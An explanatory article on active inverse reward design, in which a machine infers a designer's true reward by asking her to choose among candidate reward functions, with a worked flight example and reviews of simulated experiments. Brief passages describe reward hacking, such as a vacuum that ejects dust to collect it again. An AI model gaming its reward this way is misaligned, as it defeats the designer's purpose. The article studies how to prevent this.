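# Active inverse reward design: asking designers about candidate rewards and test environments

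## What a designed reward tells a machine, and what it leaves open

Active inverse reward design is a method for finding out what a person wants a machine to do by asking her about reward functions. A reward function is a formula that gives every possible course of behaviour a number, and the machine looks for the behaviour with the highest number. Whoever writes the formula usually leaves something out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the machine treat the designer's formula as evidence of what she wants, then ask her questions, choosing each one for what it could learn from the answer. The method extends inverse reward design, which dates from a year earlier and uses a single designed reward function without asking any questions. Questions are useful only if that single reward function leaves the machine uncertain about what the designer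 wants.

### Environments, features and weights

An environment consists of the situations a machine can be in, the actions open to it in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. It is a Markov decision process without the reward, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) calls it a world model. A machine acting in an environment produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions it goes through. Choosing a plane ticket from a list of flights takes one step, while a robot crossing a field may take hundreds.

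To compare trajectories, the machine measures them. Each measured property is a feature, such as the price of a ticket, the number of stops or the distance driven over grass, and each feature has a weight that fixes how much it counts. The reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is then the weighted sum

$$r(\xi; w) = w \cdot \phi(\xi),$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature values and $w$ the list of weights. Take a weight of −1 on each dollar of price and −5 on each stop. A 6-dollar flight with one stop scores −11 and a 7-dollar nonstop flight scores −7, so the machine buys the nonstop. Weights work as exchange rates: these ones amount to a willingness to pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every flight leaves the order unchanged.

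A reward of this form is called linear, and its features limit what it can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue colour values. Probably no weighting of these three values comes close to expressing "stay off the lava", in which case no amount of inference about the weights will help.

The true reward is the reward function that would rank behaviour as the designer really wants it ranked in every environment, but she cannot write it down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the premise that this function is too complex to codify exactly, and so treats it as a random variable whose value the machine does not know. The designer instead writes a proxy reward, which may be right only in the environments she had in mind. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell,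 Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) likewise starts from the observation that rewards written by people often don't match objectives that nobody can observe directly.

Proxies go wrong in two familiar ways. Sometimes the designer omits something she cares about, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food. Researchers call the result a negative side effect. In reward hacking, the machine scores well in a way that defeats the purpose, like a vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust so it can collect it again. In either case, the proxy may have looked good during development. A designer typically runs the machine in a training environment, watches what it does, and changes the reward weights until the behaviour is right. When she stops, she knows that the proxy works in that environment but has learned very little about whether it works in others.

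### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned that last point into a method. Their assumption is that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. She has a set of proxies to choose from and a rough idea of how the machine will behave under each. She is fallible, so she will sometimes settle for a proxy that is slightly worse than the best one, and only rarely for one that is much worse. In symbols, the probability that she picks proxy $w$ when her true weights are $w^*$ and the training environment is $M$ is

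$$P(w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \; \mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where the expectation runs over the trajectories the machine produces when it pursues $w$ in $M$. To compute it for one proxy, let the machine plan in the training environment with $w$ as its reward, score the resulting behaviour with $w^*$, multiply by $\beta$ and exponentiate. Then do the same for every other proxy she could have picked, and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one.

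The rationality parameter $\beta$ (beta) expresses how reliably the designer picks the better option. At zero, she picks at random. As it grows, she becomes certain to pick the best proxy available. If $\beta$ is 1 and rewards are in dollars, she is about 2.7 times less likely to choose a proxy whose behaviour is one dollar worse. Whoever builds the system can't observe $\beta$ directly and has to assume a value, and a wrong value causes problems of its own.

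The proxy enters this formula only through the behaviour it produces, so the machine doesn't take the weights literally. The designer is equally likely to choose either of two proxies that lead to the same trajectory in the training environment, however different their weights are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with how people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The machine reasons similarly about the rewards the designer could have written, so its conclusions depend on the environment she was looking at. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by contrast, makes the proxy independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed, so a machine has no training context to use.

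The formula predicts the proxy from the true reward, but the machine has to infer the true reward from the proxy. It starts with a belief, a probability distribution over possible true rewards, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate true reward by the probability that a designer with that reward would have picked the chosen proxy, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

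This can be written in one line, but it takes a lot of computation, because the rescaling inside the likelihood needs a sum over all the proxies the designer might have written, and every term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The second borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The machine solves the training environment with the proxy, records the average feature values, and treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times. The more reliable the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards, the larger $\beta$ is. This second shortcut works even though it discards everything about the proxy except what good behaviour looks like in one environment.

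Their experiments used Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain where a robot had to reach a target while keeping off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass; the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had never considered. Instead of having a person design the proxy reward, the researchers drew it at random in the simpler versions and fixed it at +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass in the harder ones. The robot sampled a set of rewards from its belief and chose the route with the best worst-case score across them. The researchers counted how often it entered lava.

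A robot that took the proxy literally went into the lava far more often than one that ran the inference. The advantage held when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per cell. It also held in a reward-hacking variant, where lava gave readings like the target's on one sensor and like grass's on another. All the methods did markedly worse when the reward was computed from a classifier's output instead of directly from the raw measurements. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the robot that ran the inference did worse because it had to reason about behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already sorted, which made it harder to work out both a reward that fitted the behaviour and how uncertain that reward was.

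The inference left the weight on lava undetermined, and the robot avoided lava because it planned for the worst case. If it had maximised expected reward instead, it would have acted as though the average reward function under its belief were the true one, and its uncertainty would have had no effect. The drawback of worst-case planning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to improving on this.

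### The flight example

Mindermann and colleagues illustrate the gap with a flight-shopping assistant. The designer likes cheap flights, but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight. She begins with a weight of −1 on price, and the assistant picks a 6-dollar flight. She notices that a 7-dollar flight would be better because it is nonstop, so she adds a weight of −5 on stops. Now the assistant picks the 7-dollar flight, which is the best on the list, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, because the assistant never made a mistake that would have reminded her. In the next environment, it buys a cheap overnight ticket she does not want.

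There is also an 8-dollar flight on the training list, during the day. The other details follow from the choices in the example. The 8-dollar flight must have a stop, or it would beat the 7-dollar one. The 7-dollar flight must be overnight. Otherwise a reward that penalised overnight travel and ignored stops would select it, and in Mindermann and colleagues' account such a reward selects the 8-dollar flight. With one stop each for the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights, the scores are:

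| Flight | Stops | Overnight | Reward if the overnight penalty is 3 | Reward if the overnight penalty is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dollars | 1 | yes | −14 | −11 |
| 7 dollars | 0 | yes | −10 | −7 |
| 8 dollars | 1 | no | −13 | −13 |

The 7-dollar flight is the best option in both columns, so a proxy that selects it would satisfy both a designer who hates overnight flights and one who does not mind them.

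Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Suppose the machine already knows the weights on price and stops, and considers two hypotheses about the overnight penalty, 3 or 0, equally likely. Let $\beta$ be 1, and let the designer choose among three proxies, one selecting each flight. If the penalty is 3, the 8-dollar flight is 3 points behind the best and the 6-dollar flight 4 points behind, so she picks the right proxy with probability

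$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-3} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.94.$$

If the penalty is 0, the gaps are 6 and 4 points and the probability is about 0.98. The machine observes that she picked the proxy for the 7-dollar flight. Its belief in the penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.936 / (0.936 + 0.980), or about 0.49.

The designer does mind overnight flights, yet the machine's belief that she does falls slightly. The penalty makes the 8-dollar daytime flight a closer runner-up, so a fallible designer who minds overnight travel is slightly more likely to make a mistake, and a correct choice is therefore weak evidence that she is not that designer. Changing $\beta$ does not fix this. At 0.5, the value Mindermann and colleagues used for the simulated designers in their experiments, the belief falls to 0.47, and for a perfectly reliable designer it stays at exactly 0.50. A longer list of proxies would change the decimals,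 but on these three flights no list and no value of $\beta$ could raise the belief in the penalty above one half.

A designed reward is still informative when the rival hypotheses disagree about the best behaviour in the training environment, but it is close to uninformative otherwise. Suppose instead that the machine has the correct overnight penalty of 3 but is unsure whether a stop costs the designer 5 dollars or nothing. If stops cost nothing, the three flights score −9, −10 and −8, and she would pick the proxy for the 7-dollar flight only about 9% of the time. She did pick it, so the machine's probability for the stop penalty would rise from 0.50 to 0.91.

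Two quantities keep track of this. Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th candidate true reward. Two equally likely candidates give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. In the question about stops, the designer's choice brings the entropy down from 1 bit to about 0.43. In the question about overnight flights it brings it down by less than a thousandth of a bit.

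Regret measures how much true reward a machine loses through its remaining ignorance. It is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of what the machine actually does. Mindermann and colleagues use it as their main measure and compute it in environments the machine has not seen before. They also report entropy, which can be low even when regret is high, since a machine may become very sure of the wrong reward.

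As an example of regret, suppose a new list has two nonstop flights, an overnight one at 8 dollars and a daytime one at 10. The designer's true rewards are −11 and −10, so she wants the daytime flight. A machine that follows her proxy literally assigns them −8 and −10 and buys the overnight ticket, with a regret of 1. Inverse reward design on its own does no better here if the machine plans with the average of its belief, as it does in Mindermann and colleagues' tests. The average penalty is about 1.5, so the overnight flight gets a reward of roughly −9.5 and the machine still buys it.

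A worst-case planner would assume the full penalty of 3 and buy the daytime ticket. That is the right choice for this designer, but it would waste 2 dollars for one who sleeps well on planes. Researchers still pursue robust planning as an alternative to asking. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a machine to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward that correlates with the proxy to a chosen degree.

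That kind of caution manages the uncertainty without reducing it. To reduce it, the machine needs to ask the designer a question whose answer depends on which of the two hypotheses is true. The training list already contains two flights it could ask about. The 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights swap places between the two columns of the table, but the designer doesn't have to say which of them she prefers while the 7-dollar flight is available.

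## Asking the designer to choose among a few reward functions

To learn how the designer ranks the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights, the machine has to remove the 7-dollar flight from the choice. It can offer her two reward functions, one that selects the 6-dollar flight and one that selects the 8-dollar flight, and ask which works better on this list. This is a discrete query, which asks the designer to pick the best reward function from a small listed set. In Mindermann and colleagues' version, both reward functions give no weight to stops but differ on price and overnight travel. For example, one that penalises only price would select the 6-dollar flight, and one that penalises only overnight travel would select the 8-dollar flight. Neither reward function is close to what she wants, but she only has to say which flight she would rather buy.

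Both flights have one stop, so stops cancel out. If her overnight penalty is 3, the 8-dollar flight is one point ahead (−13 against −14), and with $\beta = 1$ she picks its reward function with probability

$$\frac{e^{-13}}{e^{-13} + e^{-14}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73.$$

If the penalty is 0, the 8-dollar flight is two points behind and she picks it with probability 0.12. When she picks the 8-dollar flight, the probability the machine assigns to the penalty, starting again from even odds, rises from 0.50 to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. Entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.58, whereas her original reward function had removed less than a thousandth of a bit. If she had picked the 6-dollar flight, the probability of the penalty would have dropped to 0.23, so either answer would have reduced the machine's uncertainty.

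This is enough to change what the machine buys from the new list, where it had chosen the 8-dollar overnight flight over the 10-dollar daytime one. Its average penalty rises from 1.5 to about 2.6, so the overnight flight scores about −10.6 against −10 for the daytime flight, and the machine buys the daytime ticket. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same answer would raise the belief only to 0.70, which is just enough to bring the average penalty above the 2 needed to change the purchase.

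The example is easy because it has only two hypotheses. If the penalty could be any number, a reliable choice of the 8-dollar flight would show only that she would pay more than 2 dollars to avoid flying overnight. Her choice between the 7-dollar and 8-dollar flights depends on whether the penalty exceeds 6, and her choice between the 6-dollar and 7-dollar flights doesn't depend on the penalty. So a perfectly reliable designer could tell the machine that her penalty lies between 2 and 6, but no question about these three flights would narrow that range further.

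### One round, step by step

The machine does most of the computing before the designer sees a question. It draws a random sample of proxies, called the proxy pool, from all the proxies she might have written. Mindermann and colleagues used a pool of 100 when they tested ways of selecting discrete queries. For each proxy in the pool, the machine plans in the training environment and stores a sample of the resulting trajectories.

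The machine then takes $K$ proxies from the pool, preferably the ones it estimates will be most informative to compare, and shows them to the designer along with the behaviour each produces. She picks one. The machine uses her choice to update its belief by Bayes' rule, then uses the new belief to choose the next set.

The update uses the same model of the designer as inverse reward design. If $Q$ is the set of $K$ options and $r^*$ a candidate true reward, the probability that she picks $w$ is

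$$P(w \mid r^*, Q) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \; \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid w\,]\big)}{\sum_{w' \in Q} \exp\big(\beta \; \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid w'\,]\big)},$$

with the expectations taken as before. Only the denominator has changed. The sum over every proxy she could have written, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate, is now a sum of $K$ terms, and the machine can compute it exactly.

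The short sum also describes the designer's choice more accurately. When a designer writes a reward from scratch, the machine has to guess which alternatives she was choosing among. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. A discrete query removes that risk because the machine supplied the list of alternatives.

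The designer never has to wait for planning either. Each update scores every proxy on offer under every candidate true reward, but the machine's behaviour when pursuing a proxy stays the same, and only its score changes with the true reward. For linear rewards, the machine can store one list of average feature values per proxy and multiply it by each candidate's weights. Five proxies and a million candidates take five million of these small calculations. Rescaling the belief to sum to one takes a further sum over the candidates, which also requires no planning.

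Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the machine can cut a million possible rewards to a pool of 100 and still have most behaviours left to ask about. This overlap is a serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because demonstrations can't be used to tell such rewards apart. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) calls two sets of weights equivalent if the same path is optimal for both, since a user who sees only the path cannot distinguish them. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) simulated a mobile robot with 19 weights, and their sampling produced only 5 to 32 optimal paths, depending on the robot's start and goal.

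The machine can ask only about behaviours that some proxy in the pool produces. Its probability distribution still covers all the candidate true rewards, including those outside the pool, so it can identify a true reward that it never showed to the designer.

### Learning from options the designer would never choose

Suppose the designer is perfectly reliable and picks from the full set of proxies. Her choice identifies the best one but not how she ranks the rest. Questions about pairs can reveal the entire ranking. With three flights, a choice from the full set has three possible answers, while there are six possible rankings. For $n$ proxies, the choice has at most $n$ outcomes, and there are up to $n!$ rankings. At $n = 100$, the choice provides at most 6.6 bits of information and the full ranking at most 525.

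These are upper limits, because a linear reward can't produce every ranking. The answer to a question about two options carries at most one bit, so learning a complete ranking of 100 proxies could take hundreds of questions. The machine usually needs only the part of the ranking that will matter in other environments, which often concerns options that are poor in the training environment. For example, when the 7-dollar nonstop flight isn't on the list, the machine has to weigh price against overnight travel, and it can learn how from her choice between two flights she would never have bought.

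Asking for the best proxy again doesn't provide this. If the designer repeats the choice, that helps the machine rule out a mistake the first time, but the question is still about which proxy ranks highest.

### Tests with simulated designers

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method in two simulated settings. In the flight-shopping setting, the machine makes a single choice among 100 flights, each with 20 features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The other setting, Chilly World, is a 10 by 10 grid with random walls and 20 objects in random places. Its features are based on the distances to the objects, and the true reward gives each object a temperature, so the machine should move towards hot objects and keep away from cold ones. It may have to take a roundabout route, or give up on the best spot because the way there leads past something cold.

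Each run consisted of 20 questions about one training environment. After every question, the researchers measured the entropy of the belief and the regret across 100 new environments with different flights or object positions but the same true reward.

A program answered the questions in place of a human designer, using the formula above with $\beta = 0.5$. The machine interpreted the answers with the same formula and the same $\beta$, so its model of the designer was exactly right. The true reward always came from the machine's list of candidates, normally a million sets of weights between −9 and 9, all equally likely at the start. The finite list let the machine compute its belief exactly, so differences between types of question could not come from approximation errors. But the results only show what the method can do when its assumptions hold, and people will not meet those assumptions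 as closely.

The simulated designer was also more reliable than one might expect from a $\beta$ of 0.5. With weights and features in these ranges, two random flights differ by roughly 25 points of true reward on average. At $\beta = 0.5$, the simulated designer picks the better of two options that are 10 points apart more than 99% of the time. With the same $\beta$, the designer in the three-flight example was much less reliable because the gaps were only 1 and 2 points.

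A belief spread evenly over a million candidates has an entropy of 19.9 bits. A perfectly reliable designer who names the best of 100 flights can remove at most 6.6 bits, which leaves more than 13 for later questions.

In one experiment, the researchers tested whether small sets help by comparing discrete queries with 2, 10 and 50 options against full inverse reward design, where the simulated designer picks from all 10,000 proxies. They chose the options in the smaller sets at random, so careful selection could not explain any advantage. For this experiment alone, they cut the list of candidate true rewards to 10,000, because exact inference with the full set of proxies would have taken too much computation. They also repeated full inverse reward design 20 times in each run to see what it would converge to, though a designer would normally provide a single reward.

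Mindermann and colleagues found that larger sets did better after the first question to the designer. After as few as five questions, a smaller set had overtaken full inverse reward design, and relatively small sets could end with much lower regret. They suggest that a large set quickly reveals the best behaviour in the training environment, and the machine then needs comparisons between worse behaviours. A small random set provides some of these by chance. In the three-flight example, one of the three possible pairs leaves out the 7-dollar flight, while the full set always includes it.

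Larger discrete sets did substantially better in another experiment, in which the machine chose the options for their informativeness and the true rewards were too complex for any linear proxy to express. Performance was measured by the sum of the regrets after each question. This contradicts the earlier result favoring small sets less than it seems to, because a machine that selects its options can leave the obvious winner out of a large set as well as a small one. The experiment also assumed that a designer chooses as accurately from a long list as from a short one, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect people to be more accurate with small sets, but they did not test this or their suggestion of starting with large sets and moving to small ones.

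### Why not just compare trajectories?

Mindermann and colleagues designed their questions so that the designer can answer by looking at the behaviour each reward function produces. The machine could instead show her only the behaviour, without the reward functions. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) uses this approach. A person looks at short segments of trajectories and says which is better, and the machine learns a reward function from the answers.

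Choosing between reward functions is mathematically nearly the same as comparing trajectories. Jeon and colleagues describe both as a choice from a set of options, together with a rule that turns each option into behaviour. In a trajectory comparison the options are already behaviours, while the machine has to plan to find the behaviour each proxy reward leads to. The probability formula is otherwise identical. If the machine had asked the designer whether she preferred the 6-dollar or the 8-dollar flight, its belief would have moved to the same 0.86. Any advantage of asking about rewards must therefore come from which behaviours the machine compares or from what the designer sees.

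Short segments do raise a problem that whole trajectories avoid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Knox and colleagues, who found that how far each segment fell short of the best behaviour predicted people's answers better than the reward collected within it. A machine that assumes people add up the reward will therefore misread some answers. With whole trajectories, though, it is harder to work out which part made the difference, and a discrete query has the same drawback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also show that a machine can use both kinds of evidence, by starting with a proxy and repairing it with simulated comparisons of whole trajectories.

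Mindermann and colleagues give several reasons for asking about rewards rather than trajectories, two of which apply only to questions about the weights of individual features. Another is that the space of rewards is usually much smaller and more structured than the space of trajectories, which makes good questions easier to find. Twenty moves in four directions give about a trillion possible sequences, while a reward in Chilly World has 20 weights. Engineers have also often put considerable work into the features, and trajectory methods don't use that work. Finally, every trajectory the designer sees is optimal for some reward, so she should find it easier to understand than a random one.

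"Active Inverse Reward Design" does not test any of these reasons in an experiment with trajectory comparisons. Its experiments only compare questions about rewards with each other or with full inverse reward design. It proposes testing, as future work, whether engineered features allow more efficient questions than trajectory methods do.

Wilde and colleagues argue the opposite about structure. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few clusters. They conclude that the space of solutions is more structured than the space of weights, and that a machine that tries to learn the exact weights may waste questions on differences that never affect behaviour. I think the two sides disagree mostly about which trajectories to count.

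Mindermann and colleagues consider every trajectory the machine could produce, while Wilde and colleagues consider only paths that are optimal for some set of weights. A proxy pool produces the same kind of options, so both methods show the user similar things.

Ignoring weights that make no difference in training is also risky, as the forgotten overnight penalty shows. Wilde and colleagues found examples of both outcomes. For the simulated car, the error in the training path predicted the error in new traffic situations well (a correlation of 0.92), while the error in the weights predicted it poorly (0.28). For the mobile robot, whose features described particular areas of its surroundings, neither error predicted how well the robot would do with a new start and goal.

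The claim about optimal trajectories has more evidence behind it, though none of it is conclusive. Wilde and colleagues at first had a competing method choose its questions from random paths. It performed very poorly in the mobile robot task, so they gave it optimal paths instead. In the driving tasks, switching to optimal paths made no difference. Their users were simulated, so the experiments tested how much the machine learns from the answers, not how easily a person understands the options.

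*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples possible rewards from a probability distribution, computes the best trajectory for each and shows the user the most informative pair. In a study, 25 participants compared routes for a delivery robot and movements of a robot arm carrying coffee over a table. When asked whether it was easy to choose, they gave these pairs a median rating of 6.0 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for pairs of random trajectories. The learned rewards also matched the intended ones more closely, although for the robot arm the difference from random trajectories was not statistically significant. These results are what Mindermann and colleagues would have predicted, but the system also searched for informative environments, while the random trajectories came from randomly chosen ones, so the ratings can't separate the effect of choosing better trajectories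 from the effect of choosing better environments.

The same study shows why simulated answers are a poor guide here. In the simulated delivery task, random trajectories in random environments were competitive with the full system. Because these trajectories didn't have to reach the goal, they covered a wider range of feature values. A simulated user can easily compare two such trajectories, but people found them harder to interpret.

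Designers may choose poorly in a discrete query if they see only the formulas. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) had 11 reinforcement learning practitioners choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world, where an agent must eat but can't do so while thirsty. The participants chose on behalf of an expert and could watch videos of 12 trajectories that the expert had ranked. With only the reward functions and this ranking, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and just over half of them did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Success rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking, and to 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. Because the score revealed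 much of the answer, the experiment doesn't show how well people would choose if they simply watched the behavior each reward produces. It does suggest that even specialists shouldn't have to predict that behavior from the weights.

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison using human participants. Hwang and colleagues trained a simulated household robot that takes the reward weights as an input, so it can change its behaviour without retraining. Users then compared two groups of trajectories, each produced by a different set of weights. This is close to a discrete query with two options, since the user judges each set of weights by several examples of the behaviour it produces. Hwang and colleagues report that group comparisons were 17.8% more effective than comparisons of single trajectories in their evaluation with people. They attribute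 this to users seeing the contrast more easily across several trajectories than in a single pair, for example when one group favours safety and the other favours short paths.

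## Selecting the most informative question

With three flights, we can work out by hand that the machine should ask about the 6-dollar and 8-dollar ones. But a pool of 100 proxies allows about 75 million five-option questions, so the machine needs a score that it can compute for any question before the designer answers. Mindermann and colleagues use expected information gain, which is how much the machine expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward.

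### Expected information gain

The machine can compute a question's expected information gain directly from the definition. For each possible answer, it works out the belief it would then hold and the entropy of that belief. It averages these entropies, weighting each by the probability of the answer, and subtracts the average from the entropy of its current belief.

In the 6-or-8 question, with $\beta = 1$ and even odds on an overnight penalty of 3 or 0, the designer picks the 8-dollar flight with probability 0.73 if the penalty is 3 and 0.12 if it is 0. The overall probability of that answer is therefore 0.43. It would leave 0.58 bits of uncertainty about the penalty, and the other answer would leave 0.78, for a weighted average of 0.70 bits. The initial uncertainty is 1 bit, so the expected information gain is 0.30 bits.

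This is slow when the belief covers a million candidates, because every possible answer to every possible question needs its own updated belief. There is a shortcut. The total uncertainty about the true reward $r^*$ and the answer $w$ is the same whichever of the two the machine learns first:

$$H(r^*) + H(w \mid r^*) = H(w) + H(r^* \mid w).$$

Here $H(w \mid r^*)$ is the average entropy of the answer once the true reward is known, and $H(r^* \mid w)$ is the average entropy of the true reward once the answer is known. Rearranging gives the form that Mindermann and colleagues use, for a question with the set of options $Q$:

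$$\mathrm{IG}(Q) = H(r^*) - H(r^* \mid w) = H(w) - H(w \mid r^*).$$

Both terms on the right are about the answer, which has only $K$ possible values. Mindermann and colleagues estimated them using 5,000 candidate rewards drawn from the belief, and they note that far fewer also work.

The first term, $H(w)$, is the entropy of the predicted answer. It is high when the designer's answer is hard to predict, either because the machine is uncertain about her true reward or because she finds the options so similar that her choice is partly random. Only the first source of unpredictability makes her answer informative. The formula therefore subtracts the second term, $H(w \mid r^*)$, which measures the randomness that would remain even if her true reward were known.

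Suppose the machine offers the designer two copies of the same reward function. She picks either with probability one half, so the first term, the entropy of the predicted answer, is 1 bit, the most that two options allow. Her choice would be just as random if her true preferences were known, so the second term is also 1 bit and the gain is zero. The first term alone would give this question the highest possible score. Mindermann and colleagues point out that this term is a common criterion in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label, but that here it would favor questions with noisy answers.

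For the three flights, with $\beta = 1$ and even odds, the scores in bits are:

| Question | Entropy of the predicted answer | Expected entropy once the true reward is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or 8 dollars | 0.984 | 0.684 | 0.300 |
| 7 or 8 dollars | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.018 |
| 6 or 7 dollars | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0 |
| 8 or 8 dollars | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 7 or 8 dollars | 0.293 | 0.275 | 0.018 |

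The 6-dollar and 7-dollar flights are both overnight, so the penalty cancels. Under either hypothesis, the 7-dollar flight is 4 points ahead and the designer picks the wrong one about 2% of the time. The penalty matters in the question comparing the 7-dollar and 8-dollar flights, but the nonstop flight scores higher either way. The machine can learn only from her mistakes, which are more likely if she minds flying overnight.

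These scores depend on the value of $\beta$ that the machine assumes. For a perfectly reliable designer, the 6-or-8 question would yield the full 1 bit, while 7-or-8 would yield nothing. At $\beta = 0.5$ they yield 0.09 and 0.03 bits, so the ranking stays the same but the gap is much smaller.

The last row of the table is the original design problem, where the designer could choose among all three options. Adding the 7-dollar flight to the best question cuts its value from 0.300 bits to 0.018, because she would almost always choose the new option. So a longer list of options can be less informative than a shorter one, even if the designer reads both equally carefully.

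### Building a question one option at a time

Scoring one question takes little computation, but a pool of 100 proxies yields about 75 million possible five-option questions, too many to score them all. Mindermann and colleagues therefore build each question greedily. The machine starts with one proxy chosen at random from the pool. It computes the information gain of pairing that proxy with each of the others and keeps the best pair. It then adds the best third option to that pair, and continues until the question has $K$ options. This takes about the pool size times $K$ evaluations, or roughly 500 for five options from a pool of 100, and none of them requires new planning.

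The three flights also show how this procedure can fail. If the random start is a proxy that selects the 6-dollar flight, the machine adds one that selects the 8-dollar flight and so finds the best question. It finds the same question if it starts from the 8-dollar flight. But if it starts from the 7-dollar flight, the best question it can reach is 7-or-8, with 0.018 bits, because it never drops an option once added. Running the search from several starting points and keeping the best result would reduce this risk, but would take proportionally more computation.

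Mindermann and colleagues compared greedy selection with random questions, full inverse reward design, and a method that drew 10,000 random questions each time and chose the one with the highest information gain. This last method stood in for an exhaustive search, which would have taken too long. Each question had five options chosen from a pool of 100. As before, a program simulated the designer, and the machine was given the designer's exact $\beta$.

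Greedy selection did substantially better than random questions and full inverse reward design, which remained too uncertain to do well in new environments. Its lead over random questions grew during the run. Mindermann and colleagues think this is because little uncertainty remains by then, and a random question is unlikely to reduce it. Greedy selection also did as well as the search over 10,000 random questions, with about a twentieth of the evaluations.

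This is good evidence that greedy selection is worth using, but weaker evidence that the questions are close to the best possible. The 10,000 questions are only about one in 7,500 of those available, so the best one could be much better than anything either method found. The greedy results already include any harm from the random starts, though, so bad starts can't have been a serious problem in these settings.

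### Whether greedy selection comes with a guarantee

Greedy choices are provably close to optimal for some problems. The standard result requires that adding an item never lowers the score, and that the gain from adding an item never increases as the set grows, a property called submodularity. A greedily built set then achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for its size.

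Adding options to a question doesn't always increase its information gain, and the gains from added options don't always diminish. Adding the 7-dollar flight to the 6-or-8 question lowers the score. The first option in a question adds nothing, because a question with one option has no information value, but the second can add 0.30 bits. The standard guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and Mindermann and colleagues don't claim any guarantee.

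The machine is also greedy in that it picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. The theory is more favourable to this kind of greediness, because an extra answer never reduces the expected information. *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* (2014) cites a proof by Krause and Guestrin that information gain is submodular under certain independence assumptions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) relied on submodularity for a theorem that they claimed guarantees that a greedy sequence of questions three times as long as the optimal one would provide at least 95% as much information.

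The theorem has a gap. Information gain is submodular when the machine fixes its whole list of questions in advance. If the machine instead chooses each question after receiving the previous answer, the guarantee requires a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, which means that no answer can make a later question more valuable. Information gain lacks this property, and the extended version of the work, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), acknowledges that it offers no theoretical guarantee.

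A surprising answer is enough to break diminishing returns. Suppose the machine is 95% sure that the designer doesn't mind overnight flights. The 6-or-8 question is then worth only 0.07 bits. If she picks the 8-dollar flight, the probability of the penalty rises from 5% to 24%, and asking again would be worth 0.24 bits, provided her second answer is independent of the first. The case for greedy selection therefore depends on experiments at both levels.

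### Volume removal

An older criterion measures how much of the belief an answer would eliminate. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used it to choose pairs of trajectories for a simulated car, and found that it learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively. The machine multiplies the probability of each candidate by the likelihood of the answer, as in Bayes' rule, but skips the rescaling. The total is then less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Bıyık and colleagues give the expected value as

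$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\,1 - P(w \mid r^*, Q)\,\big] = 1 - \sum_{w \in Q} P(w \mid Q)^2,$$

where $P(w \mid Q)$ is the predicted probability of the answer, averaged over the belief. The right-hand side is largest when all answers are equally likely. This has a natural rationale, since a question that splits the hypotheses evenly lets the machine discard half of them whatever the answer.

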